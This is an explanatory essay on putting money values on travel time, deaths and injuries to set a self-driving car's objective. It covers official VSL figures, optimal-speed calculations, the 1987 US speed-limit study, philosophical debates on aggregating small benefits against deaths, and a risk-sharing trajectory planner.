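The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so that is their VSL. One person's VSL is the payment divided by the reduction in risk, here $142 ÷ 0.00001.

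The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) is easy to misunderstand. The VSL is a rate, which we quote per death just as we quote a speed per hour, even for a ten-minute trip. Nobody in the group has offered to die for $14.2 million, and a government that uses the figure is not valuing any particular person at that amount. The VSL also does not measure lost earnings, since retired people pay for safety too.

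Economists estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death or by observing their choices. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* notes that safety is a factor in many private decisions, including which job to take and which products to buy. Suppose two similar jobs differ by 1 in 10,000 in the yearly risk of death, and the riskier one pays $1,000 a year more. If workers know the risk and nothing else differs, they are charging $10 million per expected death. But dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty, remote or tiring. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, argue that omitted variables of this kind, together with a bias in which results get published, severely distort the estimates. Their evidence comes from choices about road safety, and they suspect the same problems elsewhere.

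The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Department's first official value was $2.5 million in 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the Department has since raised it every year for inflation and real income growth, without changing the method. The third digit of $14.2 million means very little, because the $9.1 million figure was itself uncertain. The Department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which introduced that figure, told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million.

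### The price of an hour

The *value of travel time* is the money value of saving one person-hour of travel. Economists can estimate it from people who pay a toll to avoid a slower free road, or from surveys. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2025) uses studies in which people choose between hypothetical trips. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* expresses the value as a percentage of hourly income, which depends on the purpose, mode and length of the trip.

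For personal travel, the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides, uses $21.80 per person-hour in 2024 dollars, or about 36 cents a minute. This figure does not represent lost earnings. Caltrans, California's transport department, uses a lower figure of $16.45 in 2021 dollars, which is half the state's average hourly wage. In its guidance for grant applicants, the US Department of Transportation (2024) counts commuting as personal travel and only trips during paid working hours as business travel.

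The slides include an example that adds the dollar value of time saved to that of deaths avoided. A railway crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, with an average of 1.52 people in each car, and seven people have died there in ten years. A bridge would eliminate both the delays and the deaths. The time saved is worth about $403,000 a year. At the 2024 VSL of $13.7 million, the 0.7 deaths avoided each year are worth $9.59 million. With future benefits discounted at 7 percent a year, the total over ten years is 1.4 times the project's $50 million cost. Nearly all of the benefit comes from safety, and the time savings alone would fall far short of the cost.

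Dividing $13.7 million by $21.80 gives about 628,000 hours per death. The newer VSL of $14.2 million gives about 651,000, although that mixes 2025 dollars with 2024 dollars. Both figures fall in the range where 50 km/h was the best of the three speeds in the 10 km example.

### Injuries, and a British comparison

Far more people are injured on the roads than killed, so the price of risk has to include injuries too. American officials price injuries on a six-level medical scale, from minor to not survivable. Police reports often use a cruder scale based on how the victim looked at the scene. Because an injury can turn out better or worse than it looked, the US Department of Transportation uses a table of probabilities to convert between the two scales. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, prices the loss of health at each level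 as a fraction of the value of a statistical life (VSL), then adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs.

In an older federal table, *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, a minor injury counts as 0.28 percent of a death, a serious (third-level) injury as 8 percent, and a fifth-level injury as 67 percent. At today's VSL, a minor injury would be worth about $40,000 and a fifth-level injury about $9.5 million. EUROCONTROL's *Value of a statistical injury* follows the same approach for Europe, with figures from a European handbook on the external costs of transport.

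British values are much lower. For 2012, the Department for Transport priced a road death at £1,703,822, a serious injury at £191,462 and a slight one at £14,760. At the exchange rate of the time, a death was valued at about $2.7 million, less than a third of the American $9.1 million for the same year. Americans probably don't care three times as much about staying alive as the British do. Differences in income explain some of the gap, but differences in method probably explain more.

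An objective that penalises only deaths would miss more than two thirds of the harm on British roads, as British officials price it. In 2024, 1,602 people died, about 27,900 were seriously injured and about 98,800 were slightly injured, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025). At the 2012 prices, a serious injury counts as 11 percent of a death, so the serious injuries together count as about 3,100 deaths. The slight injuries count as about 860 more.

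### The 10 km trip in dollars

With the American values of $14.2 million per death and $21.80 per hour, and one passenger in the car, the three speeds in the 10 km example cost:

| Speed | Time | Risk of death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | $5.45 | $0.57 | $6.02 |
| 50 km/h | $4.36 | $1.39 | $5.75 |
| 60 km/h | $3.63 | $2.88 | $6.51 |

Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves time worth $1.09 and adds risk worth $0.82, so it is worth doing. Going from 50 to 60 km/h is not, because the time saved is worth only $0.73 and the added risk is valued at $1.49.

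The car need not choose among three speeds. Let T be the value of an hour, V the VSL, and r₀ the expected deaths per kilometre at a reference speed v₀. If deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, the cost of driving one kilometre at speed v is

C(v) = T/v + V·r₀·(v/v₀)⁴.

The time cost falls as v rises and the risk cost grows, so the total is lowest where a small increase in speed saves exactly as much as it adds. Setting the derivative to zero gives T/v² = 4·V·r₀·v³/v₀⁴, and therefore

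v⁵ = T·v₀⁴ / (4·V·r₀).

With v₀ = 40 km/h and r₀ = 4 deaths per billion kilometres, the best speed is about 48 km/h. As before, the answer depends only on the exchange rate, here V/T.

The fifth root makes the best speed rather insensitive to the prices. Doubling the VSL lowers it from 48 km/h to only about 41.5, and using the low and high values from the 2013 guidance, scaled up to today's VSL, gives 53 and 44. This is useful because nobody knows the VSL to within a factor of two. But expected deaths are more sensitive than speed. Slowing from 48 to 41.5 km/h cuts them by 43 percent, so an error in the VSL that changes the best speed only slightly can still have a large effect on deaths.

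Other assumptions move the answer by similar amounts:

| Change to the example | Best speed |
|---|---|
| None | 48 km/h |
| Deaths rise with the third power of speed | 53 km/h |
| Deaths rise with the power 5.5 | 44 km/h |
| 1.52 people in the car, all saving time | 52 km/h |
| Injuries included, in British proportions | 41 km/h |
| A tenth of the risk at every speed | 76 km/h |

The injury row assumes that the British ratios of injuries to deaths apply at 40 km/h, that serious injuries rise with the square of speed, and that slight injuries rise in proportion to speed. These assumptions are crude, but leaving injuries out of the example evidently affects the result about as much as halving the VSL.

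The assumed death rate is also somewhat high. According to the Department for Transport, British urban roads had 555 deaths on 118 billion vehicle miles in 2024, or 2.9 per billion kilometres across all urban speeds. Besides fuel, the example leaves out delay to the drivers behind. Including that delay would raise the best speed on a busy road. The official value of time is based mostly on people who had to drive themselves or sit in ordinary traffic. A passenger who can sleep or work in a self-driving car may mind a longer trip less, and halving T has the same effect as doubling V.

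The last row of the table is the most troubling, because faster trips use up most of the improvement in safety. Multiplying the condition for the minimum by v shows that the time cost at the best speed is always exactly four times the risk cost. If better software cuts the risk at every speed by 90 percent, the best speed rises by 58 percent and the time cost falls by 37 percent. The risk cost must fall by the same proportion, so expected deaths fall by only 37 percent. Unless the engineer added a speed limit, an objective built from these prices would favour driving past shops at 76 km/h, which no city would allow.

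### What American states accepted in 1987

Official values rest on studies of jobs and purchases, or on surveys. A change in American speed limits provides more direct evidence about roads. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, while urban interstates had to stay at 55. In states that raised the limit, drivers saved time but more people died. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) estimated both effects in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* to find the trade-off those states had accepted.

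In a 2002 working paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that the higher speed limit raised speeds by only about 4 percent, or 2.5 miles per hour, and raised fatality rates by roughly 35 percent. These estimates imply that about 125,000 hours were saved for each life lost, a figure based on the 21 adopting states with complete data. Valued at the average hourly wage, that time is worth $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third of that amount.

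The $1.54 million is an upper bound on the VSL because the states chose the higher speed limit. A state that accepts one more death for every 125,000 hours saved must value those hours at least as much as the life. It might have accepted 50,000 hours too, so the fewest hours it would accept per death could be anything up to 125,000. To estimate the VSL itself, Ashenfelter and Greenstone modeled which states adopted the higher limit. Their estimates are generally below $1.54 million, but too imprecise to be much use.

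This bound is less than a fifth of the 651,000 hours that the official values imply. The difference is large enough to matter even though the best speed depends only on the fifth root of the exchange rate. In the 10 km example, an exchange rate of 125,000 hours per death gives a best speed of about 66 km/h, with nearly four times as many expected deaths as at 48 km/h.

The gap may exist because the states made a mistake. Vox took this view, noting that the US Environmental Protection Agency used a VSL of $7.4 million, which would make the higher limits a big net loss for society. Or the official values may be higher than what voters want their governments to spend on safety. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because the bound holds only if the states knew roughly what they were choosing. If a legislature expected a few extra deaths and got many more, its choice does not show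 that it values a life at less than 125,000 hours.

The estimated effect on deaths is also surprisingly large. Elvik's exponent of 4.6 for rural roads and motorways implies that a 4 percent rise in mean speed should increase deaths by about 20 percent, not the estimated 35 percent. If 20 percent were right and the time savings were unchanged, the states would have gained about 220,000 hours per death. That is closer to the official rate, which would still be three times as high. The study is therefore good evidence that governments have accepted far more risk per hour saved than their own guidance recommends, but weaker evidence of how much risk anyone would accept on reflection.

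### A driving reward in money

Knox and colleagues suggest using such prices in a self-driving car. Designers usually find it hard to combine attributes such as time, collisions and fuel because each has its own unit, and they often set the weights by trial and error. If every attribute were in dollars, the designer could add them. The return for a trip would be the change it causes in expected net profit across everyone affected, including people outside the car. Knox and colleagues were surprised at how easily they could price some outcomes, such as a death, using the value of a statistical life (VSL), then $11.6 million. They knew of no earlier driving system with a financial objective.

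Such a reward might subtract $21.80 per passenger-hour, the cost of fuel and wear, the price of any injuries, and $14.2 million for each death. A car that takes ten steps a second would lose about 0.06 cents per passenger at each step, and a death would cost as much as 23 billion steps. Since deaths are too rare to learn from directly, the designer would have to penalize the car for estimated risk at each step, and the estimate would have to be accurate to about one chance in a hundred million. For example, with one passenger, waiting 30 seconds for a better view of a junction costs 18 cents, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than 1 in 78 million.

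Prices are still weights, but somebody other than the engineer has chosen them, in public, from evidence about people's choices. This is better than tuning a collision penalty until the car drives nicely. It also makes the objective easier to criticise, since anyone can compare $14.2 million with the figures other agencies use, whereas nobody can say whether a penalty of 100 points is too low.

Some attributes are hard to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking the law include fines, time in court and possibly prison, which have no obvious common unit. The British Department for Transport accepts that putting a money value on some effects of its projects is infeasible or impractical, and recommends weighing those effects by other methods instead of ignoring them. A car's optimiser, however, gives no weight to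 anything missing from its objective.

The opposite error is to count a cost twice. The American crash costs already include medical and legal expenses, so a company that adds its own expected compensation payments would count part of the same injury twice. Fares don't belong in the total either, because the passenger pays exactly what the company receives.

### Whose price, and for which risk

Richer people pay more for both safety and time. If both values rise in proportion to income, the ratio of V to T is the same for everyone, and a rich passenger alone on an empty road would want the same speed as a poor one. A problem arises when one person saves the time and another bears the risk. Doubling the value of time for a rich passenger and halving the VSL for a poor pedestrian raises the best speed in the example from 48 to 63 km/h. The US Department of Transportation avoids this by publishing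 a single VSL for everybody, but a company that estimated prices from its own customers might not.

A single VSL also takes no account of age, although a person who dies at 20 loses many more years of life than one who dies at 75. If officials priced years instead of lives, a person with 60 years left would count five times as much as one with 12, and the best speed would be about 38 percent higher outside a care home than outside a university. Most people would find that perverse, particularly because frail pedestrians are slower to get out of the way. Pricing all lives equally seems better for a car, but it is a moral decision, because what people would pay for their own safety does not require equal prices.

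The context of the trip also matters. Caltrans reports that the federal value of time is $28.20 for intercity personal travel instead of $21.80, and the US Department of Transportation values waiting at twice the ordinary personal rate. At the doubled rate, a driverless taxi should drive at about 55 km/h to a waiting customer, then slow to 48 km/h once the customer is aboard. Driving an empty taxi faster when nobody is waiting saves no one time, so its best speed by the formula is zero. People may also view a danger that a company imposes on them differently from one they accept when driving. They may especially dread large-scale accidents, which Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) cover in their history of British road and rail safety values.

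The VSL applies only to small risks. A person who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would probably not accept $7.1 million for an even chance of it, and many people would accept no sum. A reward that subtracts $14.2 million times the probability of death therefore underprices large risks to one person. This should matter little for the trade-off between speed and safety. A car that estimates a 10 percent chance of killing a pedestrian ahead faces an expected cost of $1.42 million, against a few cents for braking, so it would brake even without a higher price. The exact price matters when the car weighs seconds of delay against risks of about one in a hundred million, which are small enough for the VSL to apply.

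## Whether many saved minutes can outweigh a death

An objective that adds up minutes and deaths allows small benefits to many people to outweigh the loss of one person's life. In the 10 km example, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves three minutes per trip and causes one extra death for about every 17 million trips. The axioms of utility theory do not settle whether this exchange is acceptable, because they concern how one person ranks gambles, and here the gains and the loss go to different people. Philosophers call adding up benefits and harms across people *interpersonal aggregation*, and in their arguments about it they have mostly used headaches as the example of a small harm.

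### From headaches to speed limits

Suppose a vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that consequentialists, who judge an act only by how good its outcome is, should accept that the killing is permissible if it ends a large enough finite number of headaches. Many consequentialists would rather say that one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches.

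Norcross attacks that view with a chain of comparisons. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The chain continues through worse injuries until enough severe mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough mild headaches are worse than one death. A critic could reply that one death is worse than any number of severe mutilations, but then it would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. A critic could instead reject transitivity, but then each of three options could be worse than one of the others, leaving no permissible choice.

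Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. One assumption open to question is that harms add up without limit. Suppose a broken ankle counts as 10 units of harm, while the total for sprained ankles approaches 15 but never reaches it. Enough sprains are then worse than one broken ankle, but no number of sprains is worse than two broken ankles, so the chain of comparisons fails. However, this also means that one person's sprain counts for less because strangers have sprained their ankles too. Similarly, a passenger's three minutes would count for less once a few million other passengers had saved three minutes, which is hard to defend.

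Norcross also argues that nearly everybody already accepts a similar trade on the roads. An American speed limit of 50 mph would almost certainly save many lives a year, mainly at the expense of convenience, yet most people do not think the government is obliged to impose it. Anyone who does can consider a 30 mph limit or a ban on private cars instead. Norcross examines eight possible differences between speed limits and the headache case, and rejects them all. One is that nobody can identify the victims of a higher limit, even afterwards. Norcross replies that if a governor dropped a hydrogen bomb on New York, knowing that a handful of people there had survived an earlier disaster, never learning who they were would not excuse him. Another is that the victims voted for the limit, benefited from it or accepted the risk, but some of them are children or pedestrians.

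The distinction between killing and letting die may be the one that matters most for self-driving cars. A government that leaves a speed limit alone arguably only lets people die, whereas a company whose car runs over a pedestrian seems closer to killing. Norcross answers that this distinction rules out trading a death for saved minutes only if killing one person is worse than letting any number die. It would then be wrong to shoot one man to stop a bomb that would otherwise kill everybody, including him. If killing is only ten times as bad as letting die, enough saved minutes could still outweigh it. Giving a death ten times the weight in the cost formula for the 10 km trip would lower the best speed from 48 to about 30 km/h.

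Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion by way of risk. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since on average five of them would die. But it is better for five million people to run that risk than for them all to have a moderate headache for a day. Anyone who drives to a pharmacy for painkillers seems to accept that a tiny risk of death is better than a headache. So one death is better than five million such headaches.

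### The worker in the transmitter room

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes the standard case against aggregation, from Thomas Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching.

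Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, explains why. It holds that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that a person can reject a principle only because of its effect on one person's life. Each viewer can complain about missing 15 minutes of football, but that complaint is far weaker than Jones's, and no single person has a complaint equal to all the viewers' complaints combined. Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's judgement about the match, so the case may be weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

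A crude application of the theory would forbid nearly all driving, because any victim's complaint is far stronger than a passenger's complaint about losing three minutes. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, accepts that his original formulation has serious problems, but rejects comparing the effects of single acts in this way. He discusses a man who could give up an organ, losing a few years of life so that somebody else gains many more. A principle requiring such gifts would make everyone a possible giver as well as a possible receiver, so nobody could count on keeping their organs. The reasons for and against a principle therefore include what it is like to live under it.

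For driving, this means looking at a lifetime of trips. A person who takes two 10 km trips a day for 50 years saves about 1,825 hours, or 76 days, by driving at 50 km/h instead of 40. The extra chance that one of those trips kills somebody is about 1 in 475. Weighing 76 days against a 1 in 475 risk is much less shocking than weighing three minutes against a death, although the exchange rate is the same 870,000 hours per death.

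### Accepting a risk in advance

The main reply to Norcross is that faster driving is acceptable but involves no aggregation. Each traveller may find a tiny risk worth taking for a benefit to himself, even though everyone can foresee that somebody will die. This is the idea behind *ex ante contractualism*, which compares people's complaints before anyone knows how things will turn out. Frick (2015) presents this theory in *Contractualism and social risk*.

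*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the theory with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The safe vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about a thousand will die. Ex post contractualism, the older version, compares the complaints people will have in the outcome. It recommends the safe vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Ex ante contractualism multiplies each complaint by its probability and recommends the risky vaccine.

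Frick's argument starts with one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the safe vaccine gives her an expected value of 8 and the risky one 9.99. Somebody who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell each family that the choice was in their child's interest at the time. According to Rüger, Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick.

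Suppose everybody in a city rides and walks equally often, so that each person gets an equal share of the saved minutes and of the risk. At 50 km/h, each person gains three minutes per trip and takes on an extra risk of death of about 1 in 17 million. Everyone with an exchange rate below 870,000 hours should want the car to drive at 50. Adding up the hours and deaths over a hundred million trips would then be harmless, since it only repeats a trade that is good for each person.

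Rüger objects that the theory protects people only if somebody knows who they are. Suppose another vaccine works for 999,000 children but is certain to fail for a thousand because of their genes. If the doctor has a list of their names, ex ante contractualism forbids this vaccine, since each child on the list faces certain death. If a computer fault has destroyed the list, each child's chance of death is again 0.1 percent, and the theory permits it. Rüger sees no moral difference between the two cases, because the same thousand children will die either way.

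In Rüger's harsher example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either kill one hostage or leave the other 25 with a permanent but minor disfigurement, which lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta would be the one killed, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one killed. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so ex ante contractualism permits the killing. Rüger considers this exactly the kind of aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid.

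A self-driving fleet's data could turn this into a practical problem. If a company knows only that a higher speed will kill about six more people somewhere in a city, it may be able to justify the speed to everyone. If it learns from its records that most of the extra risk falls on the children at one school, those children have a much stronger complaint. The company would therefore have a reason not to analyse its records. Frick defends acting in ignorance in a case where finding out would be very expensive, but analysing records that a fleet already collects is cheap.

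The theory can also give known victims too much priority. Rescuing one trapped miner might use up money that could lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 future miners. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, although spending the money on the future miners would save two lives on average. With 1,000 future miners it would save twenty, and Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far and must be combined with a principle about the total loss of life. Rüger calls this ad hoc. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also cannot explain why victims of risky social practices deserve compensation, since on that theory a pedestrian hit by a car has merely lost a reasonable bet.

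Ex post contractualism has a bigger problem with traffic. Over a hundred million trips, driving at any of the speeds in the example would almost certainly kill somebody, so the strongest complaint always comes from someone who dies. If the number of equally strong complaints then breaks the tie, as Scanlon originally proposed, the car should drive at whatever speed kills the fewest people, however long the trips take. Rüger favours an amended ex post theory in which the likelihood of the deaths also matters.

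### Letting only some harms add up

Many people hold an intermediate view, *partial aggregation*, on which serious harms can add up to outweigh a death but minor harms are too small to count against one. They would save a large number of people from paralysis rather than one person from death, but would not let one person die to prevent migraines, however many. *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) argues that risk makes every such view untenable. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) argues that the problem comes from cases that involve both risk and several decisions.

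Driving is one such example. Suppose a partial aggregationist holds that no number of three-minute savings can outweigh a death. On any single trip, saving three minutes still seems worth a 1 in 17 million risk of death. But over a hundred million trips, about six people die so that the others can save three minutes per trip, and the partial aggregationist would have rejected that exchange as a single decision. A human driver decides one trip at a time and never has to confront the total, but an engineer releasing a software update decides for all hundred million trips at once and needs to know which verdict is right.

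Wu replies that closely parallel arguments can be made even without risk, so partial aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together. Wu rejects those principles. This may rescue partial aggregation as a moral view, but the right speed would still depend on whether somebody decides trip by trip or for the whole fleet, whereas a plain sum gives the same answer either way.

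Patrick Tomlin's "anchoring" objection, which Van Gils also covers in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, arises if the strongest claim present determines which weaker claims count. Suppose a thousand sprained wrists outweigh one broken leg. If one death is then added to each side, the deaths cancel out, but with deaths at stake, the sprains and the leg no longer count. The result is a tie, so the thousand people no longer have the stronger case, although nothing about them has changed. On a road, somebody's life is nearly always at some slight risk, so the view needs a threshold below which a chance of death no longer excludes lesser harms. Philosophers are still working on this. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, asks how partial aggregation should extend to such risks, and Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks that modeling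 risk the same way in every case is a mistake.

### When the passenger gains and the pedestrian bears the risk

Much of Frick's reply depends on the false assumption that everybody rides and walks equally often. Suppose half of the deaths in the 10 km example are pedestrians, and a passenger considers only the risk to people in the car. With half the risk left out, the cost formula gives a best speed of about 55 km/h instead of 48, and total deaths rise by 74 percent. The pedestrians have not agreed to this increase, though the passenger may have done so when booking the trip.

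A plain sum over everyone at least includes the pedestrians, but it ignores how the risk is spread across people, as another invented example shows. In a city of a million people, half the residents each take 200 of the 10 km trips a year, 100 million in total, and the other half never ride. Pedestrians account for half of the extra deaths at 50 km/h, and each death counts as 651,000 hours, the rate that follows from official American values. The table compares 50 km/h with 40 km/h.

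| Who bears the extra pedestrian risk | Net gain per rider | Net loss per exposed non-rider | City as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million residents equally | 4.4 hours a year | 1.9 hours a year | gains 1.2 million hours |
| Only 100,000 non-riders on the busiest streets | 6.2 hours a year | 18.8 hours a year | gains 1.2 million hours |

The sum favours 50 km/h by the same margin whether the risk is evenly spread or concentrated. When people's interests conflict, ex ante contractualism follows the strongest individual claim. The riders have that claim if the risk is evenly spread, but if it is concentrated, the non-riders do, and the car should drive at 40 km/h. This seems an advantage of Frick's theory, though the theory can be applied only if someone has found out who bears the risk.

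### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for a sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so that person i has a utility function Uᵢ. It also assumes that whoever ranks policies on everyone's behalf, such as a regulator, has preferences that satisfy the axioms. Finally, the regulator respects unanimity, often known as the *Pareto principle*. If everyone is indifferent between two policies, so is the regulator, and if some people prefer one policy and nobody prefers the other, the regulator prefers it too. The regulator's own utility function must then be a weighted sum,

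W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

with positive weights, apart from an arbitrary constant.

The proof starts from unanimity, which implies that W can depend only on the individual utilities. Because the regulator satisfies the axioms, W for an even gamble between two outcomes is halfway between its values for those outcomes. Each person's utility for the gamble is also halfway between their utilities for the outcomes. For gambles with other probabilities, W and each person's utility are averages weighted by those probabilities. W therefore changes in proportion to changes in the individual utilities, which makes it a weighted sum of them.

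Harsanyi derives the conclusion that small benefits to many people can outweigh a great loss to one, at least where each person's benefit stays above some fixed size. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of his assumptions. But his theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets in the sum. A utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying a pedestrian's utilities by 100 greatly changes the sum without changing the pedestrian's preferences. Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anybody, but that observer must still compare one person's gains with another's. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Passengers who trust the software and pedestrians who do not could disagree about the chance of a crash, and so rank two speeds differently even if they valued time and safety identically.

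The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the regulator need not satisfy independence. Suppose a delivery car must use one of two similar streets every night, and adds the same small risk to whichever street it uses. Always using the first street is as good as always using the second. Independence implies that tossing a coin each night is equally good. Many people would think the coin fairer, because it shares the risk between the streets, but it gives the same weighted sum of utilities. A defender of Harsanyi could include the residents' resentment in their utilities. Fairness would then matter only to the extent that the residents knew about the risk and minded.

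### A planner that counts how risk is spread

An engineer who wants a car to share risk fairly can still give it a single number to minimise. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that works this way. At each step, it generates many possible paths for the car, estimates the risk each creates for every road user, and follows the path with the lowest score. If at least one path is collision-free and stays below a maximum acceptable risk, the score combines terms for risk, comfort and how quickly the car reaches its destination. If no path meets both conditions, the planner considers only risk.

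The risk Rᵢ to road user i is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm here means the probability of an injury at the third level or above on the six-level medical scale. The collision probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, and the angle and area of impact, with a separate model for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against lifelong injury, and they leave out age and gender.

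The risk part of the cost has four terms:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

J_B is the average risk per road user, which is the sum of the risks divided by the number of people. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it is zero when everyone faces the same risk. J_M is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, regardless of its probability, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence. It follows John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. J_R discounts risk to people who are responsible for creating it, for example by breaking traffic rules. The discount is never complete, because the planner would then give no weight to the risk of hitting them.

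Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The 100 highest risk values for each group were lower with both planners that considered risk than with the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more.

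The simulated accidents only partly support this. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and the selfish planners, and there were few accidents to compare. The simulated road users also did not react to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility term. The results show that fairness terms can shift risk away from cyclists, but not how much time this would add to trips or how many injuries it would prevent in real traffic.

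The planner's cost is a single number, but it is not an expected utility. J_E depends on the probabilities of harm rather than on what happens, so it can favour a coin toss between the two streets over choosing either one, which violates the independence axiom. The planner also compares only the people near the car over the next stretch of road, so it cannot account for the same street bearing the risk every night.

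Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight in the simulations, as an example, and leave the final weights to a social consensus. In a made-up case that shows how much the weights matter, a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. The table gives the risk to each person in arbitrary units.

| Path | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | J_B | J_E | J_B + J_E |
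|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Further out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Close, with an extra risk to the passenger | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 6.33 |

Going further out raises the total risk by a fifth but divides it equally. If w_B is 1, these two terms favour going further out whenever w_E is above 0.2, and many people might agree with that. But with equal weights, the terms also rank the third path above the first, although the third endangers the passenger more and makes nobody else safer. This happens whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, however many road users there are. A regulator who used such a ranking would violate the Pareto principle.

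A weight for equality (w_E) between 0.2 and 0.5 avoids the absurd ranking here, but the choice within that range can't be settled mathematically. The engineer must also set the weight of the worst possible harm, which penalises speed even where a collision is very unlikely, and the weight of all the risk terms against a saved minute. There are official monetary values for an hour and for a death, but not for a cyclist's unequal share of the danger. To set w_E, somebody must decide how many additional injuries to accept so that cyclists suffer fewer of them.

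## What people's choices show about time and safety

Governments base the values they assign to an hour saved and a death prevented largely on the choices people make in surveys or markets. An engineer who programs a car with those values assumes that the choices reflect a stable exchange rate between time and risk. A passenger with such a rate should reveal the same one, apart from some careless answers, when booking a taxi, filling in a questionnaire or voting on a speed limit. If the rate depends on how the question is asked, collecting more answers will not tell the engineer which rate to use.

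### How a stated-choice experiment works

In a *stated-choice experiment*, people choose between hypothetical options, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries* (Schoeters, Large and colleagues, 2022) used this method with 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Each respondent imagined driving alone along 50 km of motorway and made eight choices, each between two routes. The routes differed in cost, time, and the numbers of drivers killed and seriously injured on them each year. Every route carried 20 million vehicles a year, so respondents could in principle work out the chance of dying on one trip. The survey described the danger as being hit by another driver, so that respondents would not think they could eliminate it by driving carefully.

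This pair of routes is invented, but uses values from the survey:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €8.50 | €7.00 |
| Time | 28 min | 36 min |
| Drivers killed per year | 15 | 8 |
| Drivers seriously injured per year | 48 | 48 |

Somebody who picks route A pays €1.50 more and accepts an extra 1 in 2.9 million chance of death to arrive eight minutes sooner. One such choice reveals very little, so researchers combine thousands of them in a *logit model*. The model gives each route a score, which in the simplest version that Schoeters and colleagues fitted is

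V = −0.148 × euros − 0.042 × minutes − 0.047 × deaths − 0.008 × serious injuries.

It also assumes that random influences affect every choice, so that the probability of choosing route A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A)).

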